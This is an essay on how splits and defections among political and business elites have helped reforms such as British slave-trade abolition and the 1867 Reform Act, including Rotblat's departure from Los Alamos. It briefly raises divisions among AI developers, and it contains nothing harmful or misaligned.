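# Elite splits and reform: how defections by powerful people and companies have helped historical change, and whether divisions among AI developers could do the same

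## What is an elite split, and why would reformers want one?

An elite split is an open disagreement about policy or leadership within the group that runs a country or an industry. Reformers seldom have the power to enact reform themselves, so many have looked for allies among people who do, such as ministers, generals, landowners and company directors. Political scientists began to study these splits closely around 1980 to explain why some dictatorships in southern Europe and Latin America had given way to elections. Whether such splits can help bring about reform is now a question for artificial intelligence too, because the few companies that build the most capable models disagree about how fast the work should go and what rules should govern it.

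### The terms

An elite, in this sense, is the set of people and organisations whose consent or cooperation a ruling order or industry needs to continue as it is. Wealth or fame alone doesn't make someone part of it. Boix and Svolik (2009) start from the observation that most dictators control too few resources to govern alone, and so share power with notables. The Egyptian army belonged to the elite in 2011 because President Hosni Mubarak could not clear the streets without it.

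Elite splits range from dissent inside the regime, through organised factions, to departures to the opposition, according to del Río and Higashijima (2022) in *Elite Divisions, Party Origins, and Political Liberalization in Autocracies*. Brazil had a milder split in the early 1970s. O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) write in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* that factional quarrels led some officers to prefer a freer political system, while part of the business class wanted limited democracy because it thought state agencies had grown too large and too independent.

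A defection occurs when one member of an elite withdraws support from the common position by speaking out, leaving, refusing to cooperate or joining the other side. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas built a following inside Mexico's ruling party, then left and ran against its candidate for president in 1988. A reform coalition joins outside campaigners to inside allies who want the same change, even if for different reasons. In Kenya in 2002, older opposition parties, business people and politicians who had left the ruling party backed a single challenger and beat that party, which had governed since independence.

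### Which disagreements help outsiders

Elites often quarrel, and most of their quarrels do not benefit outsiders. Two ministers may disagree about aims, with one wanting free elections and the other permanent rule. They may both want to stay in office but disagree about tactics, such as whether to make concessions or use the police. Or they may agree on aims and tactics but both want the top job.

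In the dictatorships of southern Europe and Latin America, disagreements over tactics often mattered more to reformers than disagreements over aims. O'Donnell and Schmitter divide the members of such regimes into hard-liners, who think authoritarian rule can and should last, and soft-liners, who have concluded that the regime will soon need some kind of electoral approval and should restore some freedoms before it is too late. In a regime's early years the two can look identical because both are equally ready to repress. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, found "few true democrats" among the leaders who began these openings. They wanted either a limited liberalisation that left them in power or elections that they expected to win.

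Contests over who leads often don't cause an open split. In *Authoritarian Breakdown*, Geddes (2004) argues that rival factions in a one-party state usually gain more by holding power together than by splitting, even when they dislike each other. Kenya's politicians did split, and a competitive election gave them a way to seek power outside the ruling party. Geddes argues that military governments break down more easily because most officers care more about keeping the armed forces united than about holding office, so a bitter enough quarrel can lead all of them to give up power and return to barracks.

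Elites can also split over aims that have nothing to do with reform. Mainwaring's example is nationalists in a dictatorship who object to its open-market economics but don't want to end the dictatorship. Such a split gives campaigners for democracy no ally, but it may still help them, since protest can grow while the government is occupied with its internal disputes. Mainwaring thinks something similar happened in Argentina between 1969 and 1973, where a faction in favour of liberalising appeared only as the regime eroded.

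Direct help needs an exchange. An insider must want something that outsiders have, such as voters, crowds or a good name, and must be able to offer them something they lack in return.

### What an insider can supply

A crowd can disrupt a city and show how many people are angry, but it cannot pass a law or cancel an order to shoot. Brownlee, who compared ruling parties in Egypt, Iran, Malaysia and the Philippines, describes an opposition without insider allies as "weak and marginal" in national decisions.

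Most obviously, an insider who defects brings votes. A legislator brings their own, and a popular defector in an election takes some of the ruling party's supporters. Insiders can also bring information. Del Río and Higashijima note that quarrels among party members have exposed how regimes share out spoils, choose candidates and break their own rules, and that this exposure shows everyone else the regime is weaker than it looked. Defectors often bring money and organisation as well. Cárdenas had a following before he had a party, and Kenya's opposition drew on business owners who had stopped backing the government.

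Legitimacy is harder to measure. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) reviews the sociologist Doug McAdam's history of the American civil rights movement, in which statements of support from Presidents Kennedy and Johnson made it more respectable to take part. Their administrations also gave civil rights workers more tangible help, in the form of some physical protection.

Refusal to enforce may be the most valuable of all, because no number of protesters can substitute for it. During the Arab Spring, the armies of Egypt and Tunisia refused to fire on the crowds to protect the president. Del Río and Higashijima point out that in Syria and Bahrain the military stayed loyal, so the rulers could put down the protests and refuse to liberalise.

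Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, relay the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi's warning that a powerful ally may bring a movement resources but also make it less independent. Regular access to officials can do similar harm by alienating the movement's supporters and weakening it in the long run.

### Why insiders break ranks

Defectors may believe a policy is wrong, hope to gain on a rival, or fear that they will lose more by resisting change than by accepting it. Few people act from only one of these motives. Some of O'Donnell and Schmitter's soft-liners have got what they wanted from authoritarian rule and are ready to retire. Others want the political opening to stop before it threatens their posts, and still others hope to win office under the new system. All of them might support the same decree. Spain's business owners, who had done well under Franco,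 supported a transition partly because they saw it as the way into the European Community.

Defectors' own accounts of their motives aren't fully reliable either. A minister who leaves a failing government has good reason to say he left on principle, since new allies will think better of him. Conversely, someone who privately thinks a policy is immoral may criticize only its cost, because colleagues will listen to that argument. O'Donnell and Schmitter observe that soft-liners begin to describe democracy as the necessary outcome of a dictatorship that they "unfortunately" had to impose (quotation marks in the original).

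Three kinds of evidence are better guides to a defector's motives than speeches. The first is timing. A person who breaks with a secure government gains little by it, whereas Mainwaring describes an "opportunistic opposition" of former regime supporters whose resistance is "tentative and late". The second is what the defector gave up in income, career or liberty, though the size of the sacrifice depends on what the person values. If Geddes is right that officers can sometimes pursue their main goals better out of office, a general who hands over power may have given up very little. The third is conduct after the reform, especially whether defectors keep supporting it when it no longer benefits them. Argentina's armed forces left government after their defeat in the Falklands in 1982, and Mainwaring found them still guarding their own interests years later.

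None of these tests is fully reliable. A late defector may have had no earlier chance to defect, and an early one may only have guessed correctly which side would win. A defector's motive doesn't change how their vote counts, but it does affect what they are likely to do next. Someone who switched sides to win office has less reason to stay after winning it.

### The claim that no transition begins without a split

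O'Donnell and Schmitter made the boldest claim for the importance of splits. Summing up a research project on southern Europe and Latin America, they asserted that every transition starts as a result, "direct or indirect", of serious splits among the rulers. By a transition they mean the interval between one political regime and the next. Their claim covers only how a transition starts. In their account, it may end in democracy, a harsher dictatorship, revolution or confusion.

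The claim fits their own cases unevenly. In Brazil and Spain, senior figures chose to liberalise while the opposition was weak and disorganised. In Portugal, middle-ranking officers overthrew the regime, and popular mobilisation quickly pushed them further than they had planned. In Greece, Peru and the Argentina of about 1970, a strong civilian opposition heavily influenced the decision to liberalise, and the soft-liners needed several purges and coups before they held enough posts to carry it out. The claim relies heavily on the words "direct or indirect" to cover cases like these. It still counts as confirmed if protest divides a government and the division then opens the regime.

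Schmitter recalls in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that he and his co-author had virtually no literature to draw on and mostly "ransacked" their colleagues' case studies. Mainwaring, writing three years after the book, accepted that splits are necessary, since he found it hard to imagine regime change against a cohesive elite determined to stay in power. But he objected that people inside a regime may start to favour liberalisation mainly because of what people outside it are doing, and a history that begins with the split leaves that out.

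### Political opportunity

Scholars of protest came to study divided elites through a different line of research, which Meyer traces to Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of why some American cities had riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s and others did not. Eisinger found that riots were most likely where city government was partly open. Very open cities drew complaints into ordinary politics, while closed ones suppressed them. McAdam's 1982 book then explained the rise of the civil rights movement by changes outside it, including the collapse of the cotton economy, black migration to northern cities and a fall in lynchings, all of which made organising easier or safer.

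Features of a political system that make protest likelier or more effective go by the name of political opportunities. Sidney Tarrow, with McAdam one of the idea's main developers, added conflict within and among elites to his list in 1989, as Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, records. McAdam's list of 1996 has four entries:

- how open the political system is;
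- how stable the alignments among elites are;
- whether a movement has elite allies;
- how able and how willing the state is to repress.

The reasoning is that most people with a grievance may stay at home for decades because they expect to fail or get hurt. A split changes those expectations, since somebody in power might now take up their demand or hesitate to send in the police. More people then protest, which can create further opportunities for reform. In this theory a split works by encouraging protesters, whereas O'Donnell and Schmitter were interested in its effect on the government.

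Goodwin and Jasper object that "opportunity" can be stretched to fit any outcome. If it means anything that affects people's chance to act together, the theory is true by definition, because a movement *is* people acting together. If it is limited to a list like McAdam's, the theory fails to account for many movements, so researchers add entries to suit the case they are studying. One study of the American campaign against Ronald Reagan's Central America policy counted the president's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, which comes close to counting the grievance itself as one. With so flexible a definition, a scholar can always find an opportunity to explain a protest, or a missing one to explain why no protest happened.

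The gay rights movement shows how loosely the concept can be applied. McAdam, whom Goodwin and Jasper quote, thought that expanding opportunities could hardly explain the movement's rise after the Stonewall riot of 1969, when Richard Nixon had just entered the White House. In *Contention in Context*, Goodwin and Jasper later assembled more than fifty cases of protest and revolution to test the theory. The appendix, *Fifty Cases of Political Contention*, lists all four kinds of opportunity for gay liberation in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The periods don't match exactly, which may explain part of this large difference.

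Elite divisions clearly mattered to the emergence of protest in 24 of the 50 cases, and elite allies also mattered in 24. Wider political access mattered in eight and declining repression in seven. None of these four factors clearly mattered in 19 cases, including the Iranian Revolution. Thirteen of those 19 arose in democracies. This fits Goodwin and Jasper's earlier point that people with full civil rights need not wait for repression to ease before they organise. The table covers only how protests began, not whether they achieved anything.

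Splits could help reform even if this objection is right, but anyone who claims they do has to define a split before looking at the outcome and say when it happened. Goodwin and Jasper also class shifts in elite alliances among the things movements can usually affect only marginally, if at all, so reformers may badly want a split but have little power to cause one.

### What would count against the thesis

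Reform without an elite split would be the strongest evidence against the idea that reform requires one. Geddes holds that most of the transitions after the Soviet collapse, and most of those in Africa, did not begin with divisions in the old regime. She argues that O'Donnell and Schmitter had generalised from military governments, which are unusually prone to such divisions. Foreign armies have also removed regimes that were not splitting on their own.

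A split is not enough to bring reform. Cárdenas's departure from Mexico's ruling party did not remove it from power in 1988. Leaders can purge dissenters, jail them or buy back their loyalty. Del Río and Higashijima counted 138 major splits in authoritarian ruling parties and found that only 40 percent led to any liberalisation.

The effect of an elite split is hardest to judge when the split comes only after mass pressure. In Romania in December 1989, the security forces at first obeyed orders to disperse the crowds, and the army refused to go on using force only after protest had spread across the country. Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest within days. The soldiers did not start the revolution, but the Syrian case suggests how it might have gone if they had kept shooting. Del Río and Higashijima also point out that members of an elite are most likely to turn on a leader when the regime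 is already weak, and that a weak regime may be about to change anyway. To credit defectors with a reform, one has to know what happened before they defected, and what happened in places where an elite under similar pressure stayed united.

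## How much can acts of conscience by powerful people achieve?

Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 is the usual example of powerful people ending a profitable practice because they thought it was wrong. By the Napoleonic Wars, British ships had taken more than three million enslaved people from Africa, and about one in ten of them died before reaching the Americas, according to *The Royal Navy, the British Atlantic Empire and the Abolition of the Slave Trade* (Petley, 2015). The House of Commons rejected a ban in April 1791 by 163 votes to 88, then approved one in February 1807 by 283 to 16. The ban covered only the trade, and slavery continued in the colonies for another generation.

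Very few MPs defended the slave trade on moral grounds even in the early debates, according to British Heritage's *William Wilberforce*. So the swing can't have come mainly from MPs discovering that it was wrong.

### Sixteen years of defeats

The Quakers, a Protestant sect, did much of the campaign's organising, but they had owned slaves since they first settled in America. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes their change of mind to an unusual tolerance of dissent. Quakers had no fixed creed, so purists among them could persuade the rest that slaveholding was un-Quaker.

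Even then, people could hold a belief long before they acted on it. The Quaker banker David Barclay denounced slavery in principle, but he had built his fortune on slave-grown tobacco, and he spent more than ten years discouraging American Quakers from troubling the British government about the slave trade. He led a delegation to the Commons in 1783 only after realising that the enthusiasts would go without him (Brown 2023, *Funhouse Mirror*). The next year he took over a Jamaican farm and the 32 people enslaved on it, and did not begin to free them until 1795.

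In 1787 campaigners in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. William Wilberforce, an evangelical Anglican MP, agreed to take up their cause in Parliament. The prime minister, William Pitt, encouraged him, according to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*. Public support came quickly. By one historian's count, two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the first petition that December. Timewise Traveller's *Britain Outlaws the Slave Trade 1807* reports that in 1792 the Commons received more than 500 petitions with about 400,000 signatures.

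The abolition movement had a prime minister, a good spokesman and many voters and non-voters behind it, and it still lost. Brycchan Carey's *William Wilberforce (1759-1833)* notes that fewer than half of MPs stayed to vote on the 1791 motion. In 1792 the Commons voted 230 to 85 to end the trade "gradually", but the Lords would not agree even to that. Henry Dundas, the minister most associated with the gradual approach, later opposed abolition during the war with France. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, describes him as a "great delayer" who collaborated with the West India interest, the lobby of Caribbean planters and merchants. Pitt spoke for immediate abolition throughout but never made it government policy. In 1805 an abolition bill failed for the eleventh time in 15 years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*.

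Defenders of the slave trade kept winning by arguing that the navy needed it. The slave trade was no more than 3 percent of British trade, but the sugar colonies, which supplied about a fifth of Britain's imports, depended on it for labour. Merchant ships also trained the sailors whom the navy took in wartime. Seven senior naval officers told a Commons inquiry in 1790 that the slave trade should certainly continue. Dundas conceded, as Petley reports, that the trade was incompatible with British "justice and humanity", but still called a ban too dangerous to risk. Hansard's *Slave Trade* records an opponent of abolition still asking the Commons in 1805 whether an expensive war was the time to test "speculative opinions".

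### How James Stephen used the war

James Stephen, a lawyer who had married Wilberforce's sister, saw that patriots had good reason to object to a large part of the slave trade. British ships sold captives to other countries' colonies as well as British ones, and some ended up working for Britain's enemies.

He began with an order in council, a decree that ministers could issue without a vote in Parliament. In August 1805 he helped draft one against importing slaves into Dutch Guiana, which Britain had recently conquered. In 1806 he gave the new prime minister, Lord Grenville, a draft bill to abolish the foreign slave trade, according to Spartacus Educational's *James Stephen*. The resulting Act, a copy of which is at Royal Museums Greenwich, strengthened the order, banned British subjects from taking slaves to any foreign territory and stopped foreign slave ships from fitting out in British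 ports.

The attorney general, not Wilberforce, introduced the bill, on behalf of the government. In his speech of 31 March 1806, recorded in Hansard, he said that the bill united humanity and "sound policy", then talked almost entirely about policy. He argued that British ships were carrying captives to the Danish islands of St Croix and St Thomas, and that from there they reached Cuba, Martinique and Guadeloupe, colonies that were the foundation of the enemy's sea power. He added that it made no sense to supply captured colonies with labour when Britain might have to hand them back in a peace settlement. The naval argument had protected the trade for nearly twenty years, and now a minister was using it to stop most of the traffic.

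Wilberforce and his allies in Parliament appeared to take little interest in the bill, and it got through its early readings without attracting much notice. By the third reading, on 1 May, opponents had understood it. Hansard reports that Sir Robert Peel, a manufacturer, "took shame to himself" for having missed the earlier stages. George Rose put the loss to British manufacturers at £2–3 million a year. The bill passed by 35 votes to 13.

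The abolitionists only partly hid their purpose. Rose had already objected on 21 April. In the May debate the foreign secretary, Charles James Fox, said he doubted that the bill would gradually end the whole trade, but that he would be "ten times more enamoured of it" if he thought it would. He also promised to support total abolition whenever Wilberforce chose to propose it. Anyone listening could tell that several ministers wanted total abolition. The bill's advantage was that MPs who didn't want that could still vote for it.

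The Act ended between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British slave trade, according to Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*, and Spartacus Educational gives a higher share. The merchants with the most reason to fight total abolition had therefore already lost most of the business they would have defended. Fox moved a resolution for total abolition on 10 June, and Grenville introduced a bill in the Lords the following January. Because Grenville was prime minister, the bill was official policy, and ministers who wanted to resist it had to oppose their own government.

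Grenville thought the slave trade was a terrible injustice, but he spent much of his speech to the Lords on security. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, once France's richest sugar colony, had overthrown slavery, defeated Napoleon's army and declared independence as Haiti in 1804. Officials in London had come to think that newly arrived Africans were more likely to rebel than people born in the Caribbean, so ending imports now looked like a way to protect the British islands. "The danger is at your own door," Grenville told the planters. The Lords had repeatedly defeated abolition, but this time they passed the bill's second reading by 100 to 34. The victory at Trafalgar in October 1805 had also helped. Petley counts it among the events that weakened the old argument about the navy.

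### Planters who could live with the bill of 1806

Caribbean planters had different needs. Those in newly conquered colonies such as Trinidad and Demerara (part of Guiana) had rich, uncultivated land and too few workers, so they wanted as many captives as they could buy. Older and smaller islands such as Barbados already had dense populations, and their planters had to compete with each new Demerara plantation in the British sugar market.

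Sir William Young, a planter, supported the 1806 bill on these grounds. He told the Commons that merchants had sent out so many goods that West Indian produce had lost value, and that estate owners received less than two-thirds of what they had twenty years earlier. He called the bill "a boon to them". He said the only petitions against it had come from London, Liverpool and Jamaica. Jamaica still had uncultivated land, which may be why it objected when the other islands didn't.

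One speech and a lack of petitions can't establish how deep this division went, and total abolition was harder for the older islands to accept because it would cut off their supply of labour too. But the older and newer colonies did have different interests. David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery writing in The New York Review of Books, reports that the new sugar colonies lost about a quarter of their enslaved population between 1807 and 1834, while Jamaica lost about 11 percent. The government also restricted the sale of people from the older islands to the new colonies, so planters there lost that source of workers as well.

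### The dispute over motive

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain ended the slave trade for economic reasons. He thought American independence had started an irreversible decline in the sugar colonies, which depended on privileged access to the British market and grew more sugar than it could absorb. Overproduction, he wrote, "demanded" abolition in 1807 and emancipation in 1833. He worked from printed sources of the period and relied heavily on Lowell Ragatz's 1928 history of the planters' fall, as Drescher (2011) notes in *Antislavery Debates*. He also collected embarrassing facts about abolitionists, such as James Cropper's large investments in East Indian sugar, which competed with the Caribbean crop.

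In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher tested the idea of decline against trade statistics and found that trade between Britain and its Caribbean colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and their long decline began well after 1807. Drescher concluded that public pressure had forced the government to act against the country's economic interest. David Eltis later extended the argument, estimating that an open British slave trade would have carried at least 250,000 more Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1830.

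Most historians came to agree with Drescher on this point. Brown writes that by the early 1980s, scholars who mentioned Williams almost always acknowledged the power of his interpretations and then declared them wrong. Interest in Williams has revived since about 2000, but mostly in his separate claim that slavery helped make Britain rich. A few historians still defend a version of his account of abolition. In *West Indian slavery and British abolition, 1783-1807*, Ryden argues that a faltering sugar economy after 1799 "tipped the scales".

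Drescher and Ryden could both be partly right. Drescher measured what the colonies' trade was worth to Britain, and that value can rise while planters earn less on each barrel of sugar, which was roughly Young's complaint. Davis accepts that Drescher undercut a vital part of Williams's case, but objects that Drescher never explained why so many people at the time believed the islands were in decline. Davis suspects that the troubles of places like Barbados shaped this belief. If so, some MPs may have thought abolition would cost little, even though, judging by the statistics, it now seems to have been expensive.

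Brown's own book, *Moral Capital* (2006), is about why an organised movement appeared in the late 1780s and not before. Plenty of people had already thought slavery wrong but done nothing about it. During the American Revolution, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way for the country and the campaigners to show their moral worth. Thomas Clarkson, who gathered much of the movement's evidence, was still in his twenties and hoped to make his name. Brown doesn't think such motives made the campaigners insincere, but he believes every abolitionist, with the possible exception of the Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet, had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition.

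Brown's book, which won several prizes including the Frederick Douglass Book Prize, draws its evidence from the campaigners' lives and circumstances. It is good at explaining how a belief became a campaign, but less useful for explaining why a majority of MPs, most of whom had never campaigned for anything similar, voted for abolition twenty years later. It fits Drescher's finding that the slave trade was flourishing when the movement against it began, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reformers turned against the trade because it was no longer profitable.

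### The price of emancipation

Abolitionists expected that planters who could no longer buy captives would have to treat the people they enslaved better, and that slavery would then fade away. Most planters instead made a shrinking workforce work harder. Sherwood writes in *The Nefarious Trade* that slave traders evaded the law by sailing under foreign flags, and Parliament had to toughen it in 1811.

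Many politicians who had been willing to end the slave trade were in no hurry to abolish slavery itself. George Canning, foreign secretary from 1822 to 1827, said he abjured "the principle of slavery" and brought resolutions for gradual abolition to the Commons. He then let people with West Indian interests decide which reforms were suitable, Brown writes in the London Review of Books. Canning's moral position was close to Wilberforce's, at least in public, but enslaved people gained almost nothing from it.

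Enslaved Jamaicans rose in revolt at the end of 1831. Drescher writes that the leaders of this revolt and of an 1823 rising in Demerara tried to limit violence and to negotiate, and that this strengthened abolitionists in Britain and brought emancipation closer. But news of a revolt in Dominica had reached London shortly before the 1791 vote and hardened opinion against abolition. By 1831, a large movement was ready to argue that slavery, rather than the campaign against it, caused revolts.

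The Parliament that voted for emancipation in 1833 was the first elected after the Reform Act of 1832, which had widened the vote and removed many of the small boroughs where money could buy a seat. Almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833. One petition, nearly half a mile long, had the signatures of 187,000 women. The planters were also short of money. *The West India Sugar Crisis and British Slave Emancipation, 1830–1833* describes the crisis of 1830–1832 as a "shattering blow" to an economy already in long decline. This supports Williams better than anything from 1807 does, although Davis notes that the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until 1834.

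Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million, while Britain spent about £12 million over the half-century after 1816 trying to suppress the slave trade at sea. Owners pleaded hardship. Mary Sutherland of London said she would face "positive starvation" without compensation, as quoted in Kumarasingham's review of a history of the owners' lobby. The nearly 800,000 people freed by the Act received nothing. Most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", under conditions close to slavery, until 1838.

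The payment bought the consent of people who could otherwise have delayed the law or obstructed it in the colonies, and it may well have brought emancipation forward. It also reflected the fact that campaigners, ministers and owners negotiated the terms in London, while enslaved people influenced the terms mainly by rebelling. Brown says none of the abolitionists took an interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves.

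### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, in early 1944. He thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying over dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in the year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

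Rotblat's departure made no visible difference to the project. The laboratory tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japanese cities in August. Security officers had compiled a file of false claims that he planned to pass secrets to the Soviets. Their chief admitted that the file was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

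Rotblat's reasons for leaving may also have been more mixed than his account suggests. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) cites the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. James Chadwick, who led the British team, was in a dispute with Groves over French scientists on the project and wanted to simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. After the war, Rotblat also spent some years teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. Wellerstein still thinks Rotblat's ethical convictions were obvious, and his later life supports that, since he moved his research into medicine and campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades.

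Sincerity, then, doesn't explain why abolition succeeded and Rotblat's refusal changed nothing. Barclay and Canning had doubts about slavery but kept their posts, while Rotblat resigned and the project continued without him. Ministers and MPs have a share in the decision, and a government that can't find enough votes has to change its plans. An employee who resigns from a weapons laboratory or an AI company withdraws only one person's work unless others follow.

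Some of Rotblat's colleagues might have left too. Several later told him that they had agreed the work should stop once the German threat was gone, but they feared for their careers. Others wanted to see whether the physics worked, or believed the bomb would save American lives. Most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how their work would be used. Because he had been ordered to keep silent, he could not try to persuade any of them before he left, and the public learned his reasons only when he published them in 1985. The abolitionists, by contrast, had spent years before 1807 telling people what happened on slave ships, including through a widely copied diagram of the *Brookes* that showed 454 people packed into its hold.

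Wilberforce could also fail eleven times and try again, because he kept his seat when he lost a vote, while a resignation can be used only once. Stephen won over people who didn't care about slavery by offering them a way to hurt France, but it's hard to think of anyone in Washington in December 1944 who stood to gain from stopping the bomb.

Pitt's record suggests that rank alone doesn't explain how much an act of conscience achieves. He had far more power than Rotblat and the same freedom to speak, but he failed for almost twenty years to get abolition through Parliament, partly because he left his own ministers free to oppose it.

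Rotblat had more influence after the war, when he stopped acting alone. He helped found the Atomic Scientists Association, which sent an exhibition about nuclear energy around Britain by train, and his work with Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the nuclear threat. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He had faced the spying accusation for much of that time, and the United States did not let him back in until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

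## When has rivalry between parties widened the vote and civil rights?

Rivalry inside an elite can produce reform without a change of heart. In April 1866 Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the House of Commons, warned that a wider vote would hand the country to "a horde of selfish and obscure mediocrities", as Carlisle recounts in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*. The next year he took charge of a bill that enfranchised far more working men than the 1866 bill he had opposed. He was now in office without a majority and saw a way to take a popular cause from the Liberals, though his opinion of working men had probably not improved much.

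### The Liberals defeat their own bill

Before 1867, a man in an English borough (a town with its own MPs) could vote if he occupied property with a rental value of at least £10 a year, but few workers did. William Gladstone, the Liberal chancellor of the exchequer, told the Commons that only 68 of Rochdale's 1,358 voters were working men. His bill of 1866 would have lowered the threshold to £7 and given the vote to some lodgers and men with £50 in a savings bank. According to the website ConservativeHome, the bill would have added 200,000 to 400,000 voters.

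The Liberals had a majority, but some of their MPs thought even this went too far. Robert Lowe, the rebels' best speaker, asked the Commons whether they would look for "venality", "ignorance" and "drunkenness" at the top or the bottom of their constituencies. Opponents nicknamed his group the Adullamites, after the malcontents who joined David in the cave of Adullam. The Adullamites helped the Conservatives defeat the bill in June, and the government resigned.

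Few MPs of either party opposed all change. According to a review of *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867* in Reviews in History, the historian Robert Saunders argues that reform bills had kept failing since 1852 because MPs couldn't agree on which men should get the vote. Each scheme would produce a different electorate, and so a different balance between the parties. Many Liberals also feared that workers would outnumber every other class of voter, and wanted a voting qualification they could defend against later demands to widen the vote.

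### Disraeli carries a wider one

Lord Derby formed a minority Conservative government, and Disraeli managed its reform bill in the Commons. Since opposing the first Reform Act in 1832, the Conservatives had looked like the party that distrusted the people. In his reply in Reviews in History, Saunders says Disraeli was "not a reformer by conviction" but understood that another Liberal act would make this reputation permanent, while a bolder Conservative one might end it.

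Disraeli's bill offered the vote to every borough householder who paid his local property tax, known as the rates, in person. This excluded "compounders", the many poorer tenants whose landlords paid the rates and added them to the rent. Three cabinet ministers resigned in March 1867 because they thought even this conceded too much.

Disraeli then accepted one Liberal amendment after another. In May a Liberal backbencher, Grosvenor Hodgkinson, proposed abolishing compounding, so that these tenants would pay their own rates and qualify. The encyclopedia article *Reform Act 1867* reports that a single opposition amendment trebled the number of men the bill would enfranchise, and that Disraeli "simply accepted it". He could not have outvoted a united Liberal party, and he might have lost office if the bill failed. Many Liberals did not want it to fail either. Their party had defeated a Conservative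 reform bill in 1859 because it was too limited, then failed to pass one of its own.

The bill, which was far more radical than the moderate one the Adullamites had brought down a year earlier, became law on 15 August 1867. According to UK Parliament, it increased the electorate in England and Wales from one million men to two million, or about one man in three by Carlisle's estimate.

Disraeli did not plan all this. Carlisle suspects that some MPs, perhaps enough to decide the outcome, did not understand the implications of what they voted for. One complained that "it was quite impossible to know what was going on". Disraeli's party also did not get the reward it hoped for, at least at first, since the Liberals won a decisive majority in 1868. He had taken some precautions against that. The historian K. Theodore Hoppen, whom Carlisle quotes, thinks Disraeli changed constituencies to create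 "a system in which Conservative voters counted for more". Still, a party only has to expect an advantage to vote for reform, and the new voters kept their votes when that expectation turned out to be wrong.

### What the crowds in Hyde Park changed

After the Liberal bill fell, the Reform League, a largely working-class organisation, called a demonstration in London's Hyde Park for 23 July 1866. The government banned it, but a large crowd broke down the railings to get in and fought with police. In May 1867 the League defied a second ban. Spencer Walpole, the home secretary, let the meeting go ahead and resigned shortly afterwards. Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment eleven days after that meeting.

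Historians disagree about whether the crowds caused the concession. Royden Harrison, a historian of the labour movement, thought that the League's defiance in May helped turn a limited bill into a wide one. The encyclopedia entry *Second Reform Act*, by contrast, states that there was "never any threat to the social order" because the leaders wanted parliamentary reform, not revolution. Saunders takes a middle position, believing that the League and its allies made further delay impossible but that Parliament decided how far the reform went.

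Saunders's division of the credit seems about right. The demonstrations help to explain why a party that had just defeated one reform bill introduced another within months. They do less to explain why that bill grew, because Disraeli lacked the votes to resist Liberal amendments and so already had a reason to accept them. The eleven-day gap suggests a connection, but it is also what one would see if the two events had little to do with each other. Some governments reform because they expect a revolution, but Britain's in 1867 doesn't seem to have been one of them.

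### Why existing voters might want company

Disraeli's ambitions explain why he offered the vote to more people, but not why the men who already had it accepted a change that made each of their votes count for less. Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that many of these men stood to gain.

In their model, two parties compete by promising to spend public money on patronage, meaning jobs, contracts and favours for particular people, or on public goods such as sewers, which benefit everyone. Politicians can direct patronage to the voters most likely to switch sides and give little to loyal voters, whose support they can count on anyway. Adding voters makes patronage a worse way to win elections because the same money has to win over more people, while a sewer serves a new voter at no extra cost.

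Suppose a town has 500 residents, of whom 100 can vote, and £400 to spend. Each of the two parties has 30 loyal voters, and the other 40 vote for whichever party offers them more. New drains would cost the whole £400 and be worth £6 to each resident. If one party promises drains, its rival can promise the 40 floating voters £10 each and win all of them, so the town gets patronage instead of drains.

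If the other 400 residents also get the vote, and the same proportion of them are floating voters, there are now 200 floating voters. To outbid a promise of drains, a party has to offer each of them more than £6, so £400 is enough for only 66. The other 134 prefer the drains, so the party that promises drains wins.

| Group | Gain per person with 100 voters | Gain per person with 500 voters |
|---|---|---|
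| 60 loyal voters | £0 | £6 |
| 40 floating voters | £10 | £6 |
| 400 new voters | £0 | £6 |

Sixty of the original 100 voters do better after the extension, so a majority of the elite would favour it even if the other 400 residents had never asked for the vote or rioted. These figures are invented to illustrate Lizzeri and Persico's reasoning. In their own simplest example, no member of the elite loses anything, because the favoured voters had been getting bribes worth almost exactly as much as the public good.

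Whether a majority of the elite supports a wider vote depends on the value of public goods such as drains. If the parties have only money to share out, or if public goods aren't worth much, the whole elite opposes new voters because they would be more people wanting a share. Lizzeri and Persico think that the rapid growth of British cities raised the value of public goods enough for a majority of the elite to change sides. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32. Wealthy families could not avoid diseases that started in poor districts, and people at the time knew this, although most of them blamed bad air.

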